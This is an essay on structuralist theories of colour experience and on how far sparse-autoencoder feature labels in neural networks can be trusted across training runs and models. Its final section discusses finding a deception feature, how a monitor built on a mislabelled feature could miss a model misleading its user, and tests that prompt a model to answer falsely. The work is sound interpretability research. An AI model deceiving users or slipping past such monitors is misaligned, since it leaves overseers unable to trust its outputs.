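John Locke asked in 1690 whether a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. If both people had always called violets violet and marigolds yellow, they might never find out. This is an argument from symmetry. If some rearrangement of colour experiences leaves all the relations between them unchanged, two people could differ by that rearrangement and still agree on every judgement of similarity.

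Whether such a rearrangement exists depends on the shape of colour space. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes a common picture in which hue runs around a circle, brightness runs up and down, and colours become more saturated towards the outside. If this shape were perfectly symmetrical, we could rotate or reflect the hues without changing any relation between colours.

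Structuralists such as Lyre, who define an experience by its relations to other experiences, reply that colour space is irregular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging the two would change how brightness relates to hue. People also see some shades as purely one hue, such as a yellow with no trace of red or green, while orange always looks like a mixture. Exchanging yellow and orange would therefore be noticeable. Red and green both have pure shades, so some other irregularity is needed to rule out exchanging them. Colour space does seem irregular enough to help identify colours, since Kawakita and colleagues matched about half of 93 colours between groups of people without using the labels.

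But irregularity rules out only rearrangements of the same experiences, not a person whose colour experiences are entirely different from ours but have the same relations to one another. A structuralist can reply that such a difference is impossible because there is nothing more to an experience than its relations, but this assumes the claim that the example challenges.

Anyone who defines experiences by their relations has to say which relations. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* gives the example that redness is more similar to orangeness than to blueness. Yellow is also more similar to orange than to blue, so many more relations would be needed to single out red.

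Newman's objection also applies here. Kleiner argues that when researchers say experience has a certain structure, they usually require only that the experiences exist and that some relation arranges them in the right way. Any set of the right size meets the second condition. Kleiner instead proposes a stricter definition, developed with Tim Ludwig, which requires the relation itself to correspond to something in the experience. We can tell people which relation we mean, such as how similar two colours look. Kleiner doubts that this works for other animals, or for language models, which don't use language as we do.

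### Evidence, identification and constitution

These are three different claims: that relations are evidence of what a state represents, that they identify what it represents when we have a reference, and that they make it represent what it does.

Relations are evidence for an interpretation only if they fit it better than its rivals. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples are usually red. A response to colour could easily be mistaken for a response to ripeness. A similarity matrix would have the same problem, since ripe apples would resemble one another on either interpretation. Adding apples that stay green when ripe would separate the two interpretations.

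Identifying concepts from structure requires a reference structure with known meanings, a true counterpart for each concept, and no symmetry or false match that fits as well. It doesn't require a theory of meaning, because a concept's place in a structure can identify it without being what gives it its meaning, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without making them who they are.

The claim that relations constitute content is much stronger. Its defenders must say which relations count without choosing them to fit the desired result, and show that two states in the same position in a structure can't differ in content. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a well-known challenge to this claim. He imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid its people call water has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate there would have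 the same internal relations, but Putnam argued that their words for water refer to different things. Someone could accept this and still hold that relations constitute experience, since both liquids look and taste the same.

Lässig began with a version of the claim that concerns experience. The same string of bits can be an image or a sound, depending on the program that reads it, but a brain state of seeing a red square can't also be one of seeing a green triangle. Lässig hypothesizes that relations inside the brain explain this difference. His decoding experiments show that relations can carry a lot of information about what neurons represent, but they can't settle whether relations constitute what neurons represent. Even if two networks' states got their content entirely from the inputs that cause them, similar training could still give the networks similar relations, and matching the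 networks by those relations would work just as well.

To tell these possibilities apart, we would need two networks with the same relations but different causes. Suppose we train one network on ordinary photographs and another on copies with the red and green values swapped in every pixel. If we also swap the corresponding starting weights and otherwise train them identically, the second network will respond to each altered photograph exactly as the first responds to the original. All the internal relations will be identical, and a perfect matching will pair the state that red patches produce in the first network with the state that green patches produce in the second. If relations constitute content, these two states represent the same thing. If causes do, one represents red and the other green, and copying the label "red" from the first network to the second would be a mistake. We could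 detect the difference by showing both networks the same red patch, but not by comparing their similarity matrices.

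## When can a label for a network feature be trusted?

The two networks with swapped colours had identical relations because we built them that way. Labels on real networks go wrong for more ordinary reasons, some of which arise before any matching. To match the features of two networks, we need a list of the features in each, and the usual tool for making these lists gives a partly different one every time it runs.

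### How a sparse autoencoder lists features

Since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a layer's neurons make a poor list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a longer list of directions and rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of a few of them. If $h$ is the layer's activity for one word, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

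The encoder produces one number per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. In the common TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, for example, the autoencoder must rebuild each activity vector from at most 64 directions.

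The features come without labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers add them afterwards, based on the inputs that activate a feature most or the effects of changing it. A language model can write the labels, and an automatic test can then score how well each label predicts where its feature is active.

Matching features by their relations requires the list of features to be stable across runs. If a second run replaces a third of the list, a third of each remaining feature's similarities to the others change.

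### Do two runs give the same list?

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described sparse autoencoder training as robust to the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

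On a small language model, Pythia 160M, two autoencoder training runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others. They note that earlier studies with higher agreement used fewer features and a different type of autoencoder.

Both autoencoders take their input from the same layer, so their directions have the same coordinates and this pairing could compare them directly, without shared inputs or relations. Most features still had no close partner, even though this is much easier than matching two networks.

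Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature assigned to it in the other run responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a given run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because the list of features was shorter and only the decoder directions had to match. More training helped, but about 8% of features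 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features were active less often and had less effect on the model's predictions. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Together, though, they occupied much the same region of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but divided up the plane differently each time. In such a case, a label could be justified for the whole plane but not for any one direction in it.

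### Why the most important features varied most

The features that matter most to a network can be less stable than typical ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

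They traced this to a few extremely large values in the network's activity, which put 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the activity is (2, 0). An autoencoder can rebuild the activity with one feature, (1, 0), with a weight of 2. It can also use two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a weight of 1.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are exact, and TopK doesn't penalize either one as long as $k$ is at least 2, so different runs learn different sets of features.

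The same example shows why these features look important. If we remove one of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (1, 0.75), which adds an error in a direction where there was no activity. Delisle and Tan found that, in four models, such errors accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a top feature. A large effect on the network's output is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real unit of the network.

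One remedy is to penalise the sum of the weights, which favours the single feature because its sum is 2 rather than 2.5. This raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%. Another remedy, removing the dominant direction before training, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But the share of the whole list that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains only part of the instability.

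### Same direction, different effect

Two features that point in the same direction may not be interchangeable. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or point at right angles but always be active together. Their method pairs features by how they respond to the same documents, and it allows partial matches. In one small model, two features from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's activity, which suggests that the second feature is broader.

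In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effects of matched features from different runs. Li removed a feature from one layer of a vision model, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the feature from another run that had the most similar direction. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

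Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the length of the list. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or left the second autoencoder's directions random. The test therefore detects real correspondence, but it also shows that the best-matching direction often has a different effect. Li could not determine whether the pairs that passed also kept their names, because the available labels for objects in the images covered too few features.

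### Features in different models

Two different networks have no common coordinates, so researchers need another way to pair their features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two language models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or had no top keyword in common, which left about 10% to 30% of the pairs.

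They compared relations only after this filtering. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, a measure that allows linear maps before the comparison gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances themselves, gave only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. For matching by relations, 0.195 is the relevant score. The relations agree more than chance would explain, although the filtering favoured pairs that were likely to agree.

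Researchers can also train one list of features for several models at once, again with shared inputs. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, showed the same images to three vision models and trained an autoencoder to rebuild the activity of all three from the features of any one. They found shared features for colours, textures and parts of objects, as well as some that were specific to DINOv2. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared list for four language models on matching stretches of text. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate lists did. A feature's activity correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as when the researchers trained separate lists and paired the features afterwards. Descriptions written for the shared features also worked across the models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that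 one shared autoencoder kept 94% to 99% of the usefulness of separate ones.

These results are good evidence that one list can serve several models, but weaker evidence that the models would have arrived at the same list independently, because the training rewards features that work for all of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two independently trained language models, one of which uses only part of its network for each word. It counted 18,940 shared features and 910 found only in that model, but warns that the standard training method overestimates how much very different models share. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), penalising the size of the features' activity can cause the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model.

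### Has anyone matched features by relations alone?

No published study seems to have matched sparse autoencoder features between networks using only the relations among the features. The closest test is in Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They trained autoencoders on three vision models and tried to make feature 17, for example, stand for the same concept in each. Some versions of the training used information about which activity vectors came from the same image, while others only tried to make the overall distributions of vectors alike.

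They scored translation, which is how well one model's activity can be rebuilt from another's features, separately from concept consistency, which is whether features with the same number work as the same concept. Higher is better:

| What the training could use | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment between models | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Overall distributions only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
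| Distributions and 1 image pair in 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| Distributions and 1 image pair in 100 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| All image pairs | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Without known pairs, no version scored above zero on concept consistency. Adding cycle-consistency, one of the losses in vec2vec, didn't help. Knowing a small share of the pairs restored most of the alignment, much as anchors did for whole embedding spaces.

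Matching by relations might still work, because it compares tables of similarities rather than making two distributions alike. On text embeddings, mini-vec2vec matched the relations between clusters and succeeded where adversarial training often failed. But features look harder to match, because there are tens of thousands of them, many have no counterpart, and the correlation that Lan and colleagues measured is low, at 0.195. At that correlation, the algorithm from Huang and colleagues would have to guess about 700 starting pairs, according to their rough rule for random points. Other algorithms might need far less information, but nobody has shown that they work on features.

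### Same predictions, different representations

Two networks can give exactly the same answers and still represent their inputs differently. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple proof. Split a network into a part $h$ that produces the representation and a part $c$ that turns it into a prediction. Now add any further information $q(x)$ about the input to the representation, and let the second part ignore it:

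$$h'(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c'(u, v) = c(u).$$

Every prediction stays the same, but the similarity matrix can change. If $q$ records the background of each photograph, for example, pictures with the same background move closer together. A property of the representation follows from the predictions only if every representation that could produce those predictions has it.

The ambiguity remains even if the network uses everything it represents. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. A second network adds the second coordinate to the first, so the cat stays at (1, 0), the dog becomes (1, 1), and their similarity rises to 0.71. The next layer can undo this change, so the two networks can behave identically.

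Researchers who can look inside a network can examine its representation directly instead of inferring it from the network's answers. The result matters when they assume that an unlabelled network has the same structure as the reference network because it performs the same task equally well.

Some results are also positive, but they rely on stronger assumptions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden variables, such as whether a picture contains an elephant, generate the data through an invertible function. If a network trained to classify the data reaches the best possible solution, and every hidden variable matters for the task, the network's representation is a linear function of those variables. If only a few variables are active at a time, and some further conditions hold, sparse coding can then recover the variables.

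Even in this ideal case, the recovered variables have no names. Recovery up to a linear map can change the similarity between cat and dog from 0 to 0.71, as in the example, so a method that compares similarities needs a stronger guarantee. Sparse coding recovers the variables but not their order, so we would have the right variables without knowing which one represents the elephant.

### How large should the margin be?

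When a search has matched an unlabelled feature to a named one, the first check is how much worse the best alternative fits. In the earlier example with cat, dog and car, the best pairing had a mismatch of 0.09, and the runner-up, which swapped cat and dog, had one of 1.29.

To turn that gap into odds, assume that under the correct pairing each distance differs from its counterpart by independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. The probability of the observed distances under a pairing with cost $C$ is then proportional to $e^{-C/2s^2}$. If the two pairings were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the better one are

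$$\frac{P(\text{best})}{P(\text{rival})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{rival}} - C_{\text{best}}}{2s^2}\right).$$

With a noise variance of 0.1, the gap of 1.2 gives odds of $e^{6}$, or about 400 to 1. If the rival pairing's error had been 0.18, the gap would have been 0.09 and the odds only $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.6 to 1. The better pairing would then be right about 61% of the time, even though its error is half the rival's.

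Each label has its own margin, which is the difference in mismatch score between the best pairing overall and the best pairing that gives the feature a different name. Swapping cat and dog doesn't change the label "car", and the best pairing that does change it has a mismatch score of 18.69. The label "car" is therefore much safer than "cat", even though both come from the same match. We should calculate this margin for any label that matters.

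The odds are easy to overstate:

- There may be many rivals. If a thousand wrong pairings each cost 1.2 more than the best one, the best one has only a 29% chance of being right.
- The noise variance may be wrong, and estimating it usually takes some known pairs. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the odds of 400 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1.
- Errors in distances are rarely independent. A model that represents dogs unusually will have errors in all of the dog's distances at once.

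The formula also assumes that one of the two candidates is correct. We can partly check this from the cost. Three distances with a noise variance of 0.1 should give the correct pairing a cost of around 0.3, so 0.09 is plausible. If the best pairing had a cost of 5, we should doubt it even if every other pairing had a much higher cost.

Adjusting the models before comparing them makes the best fit less trustworthy. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They simulated answers from one model at a time, then fitted a linear map for each of the 20 models to predict those answers. The model that had produced the answers was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated answers. Guessing would have identified the right model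 5% of the time, so the method was still informative.

### Symmetries, controls and decoys

Lan and colleagues cite findings that features for the months form a circle in several language models. If the months were evenly spaced, rotating the circle would leave the distances between them unchanged, so those distances couldn't show which month is which. We can test for this kind of ambiguity by matching the labelled reference with a copy of itself, after adding noise about as large as the difference between the two networks. Since we know the correct matches, we can see which items get swapped, and we shouldn't trust relational labels for those items.

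A label also needs to score better than labels the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that random features did as well as trained ones on tests of automatic labelling, probing and causal editing.

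A control for matching should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layers and settings, as in null calibration. It must use scrambled similarities or an untrained network, to measure how good a fit and how large a margin the search still finds. Shuffling the order of the items isn't enough, because the search is designed to undo that.

Decoy tests check how a labeling method behaves when the right answer is missing. One-to-one pairings of equally long lists, and couplings whose rows must add up to fixed weights, give every feature a partner even if it has no true one. To measure how often this produces wrong labels, we can delete from the reference some concepts that we know the other network has. The features for those concepts should then get no label or one with a very small margin. If 30 out of 100 get a confident wrong label instead, the method's other confident labels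 deserve similar suspicion. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies how language changes, uses a related control for features that seem specific to one period or language. It trains a second model on data with no systematic difference, and accepts the real result only if it contains at least twice as many specific features as the control.

### Seeds, anchors and interventions

The next check is to retrain the autoencoders for both networks with new seeds and repeat the match. A trustworthy label should be assigned to nearly the same direction each time. This can reveal labels that depend on chance, but it will miss a false match that fits better than the true one, because the matching procedure will keep selecting it.

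We can test a match between features and concepts with held-out anchors, which are features whose meaning we know from other evidence and don't use in the search. A few anchors are enough to reveal a badly wrong match, such as one that shifts every month by the same number of places, but showing that a method is reliable takes more. To be 95% confident that it names at least 95% of similar features correctly, we would need to test it on 59 randomly chosen anchors and find no mistakes. The anchors must also be as hard to label as the feature in question. Success with weekdays and colours is weak evidence that a method can identify a concept with many near-synonyms.

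Finally, changing the feature should change the network's behaviour as the label predicts. The prediction must be specific, because Delisle and Tan showed that removing a feature can do great damage just by disrupting a cancellation. If a feature stands for French, suppressing it should make the model worse at French but leave its German and arithmetic mostly intact, and suppressing a random feature of similar strength should not have the same effect.

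Anchors and interventions can catch different mistakes. In the two colour-swapped networks, removing the matched "red" states would change the outputs for corresponding photographs in the same way, so only an anchor could reveal the error.

### Could we find a feature for deception?

Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check that "a model will never lie". Their results make this much harder. A feature missing from one run's list may appear in the next, so failing to find a feature for deception would not show that the network has none.

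Deception probably has many close neighbours, including fiction, sarcasm, secrecy, honest mistakes and other people's lies. Roads and Love found that swapping two related concepts barely worsens the fit, so a match might identify one of these neighbours instead of deception itself. A monitor built on a feature that really represents stories about liars would flag novels, and might miss cases where the model misled its user.

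The reference model may also have no counterpart to the feature being labelled. It would probably be a smaller or older model that researchers understand better. It might represent lying as a topic, because people write about it, but have nothing that corresponds to an intention of its own to mislead. The search could then give the new model's deception feature the name of whichever concept fits best. If "fiction" had a cost of 0.5 and "secrecy" a cost of 1.7, the formula would give odds of 400 to 1 for fiction over secrecy, although both are wrong. The cost of the best match might also look normal, if fiction relates to the other concepts in the set in much the same way as deception does.

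A relational match could still suggest which features to test. Researchers could ask the model questions that it reliably answers correctly, then give it a reason to answer some of them falsely. A deception feature should be active for those false answers, but not when the model makes an honest mistake or writes dialogue for a dishonest character. Suppressing the feature should restore the correct answers without making the model worse at writing that dialogue. Passing these tests would be much stronger evidence for the label than a good relational match, though only for the kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce.

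Where labelled examples of a concept exist, an ordinary probe trained on them may work better than a feature list. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites findings that probes built on autoencoder features do worse than ordinary probes trained on labels, and says that researchers at DeepMind found much the same on a safety-relevant task. Matching by relations would be most useful for concepts without labelled examples, but nobody can supply held-out anchors for those concepts.
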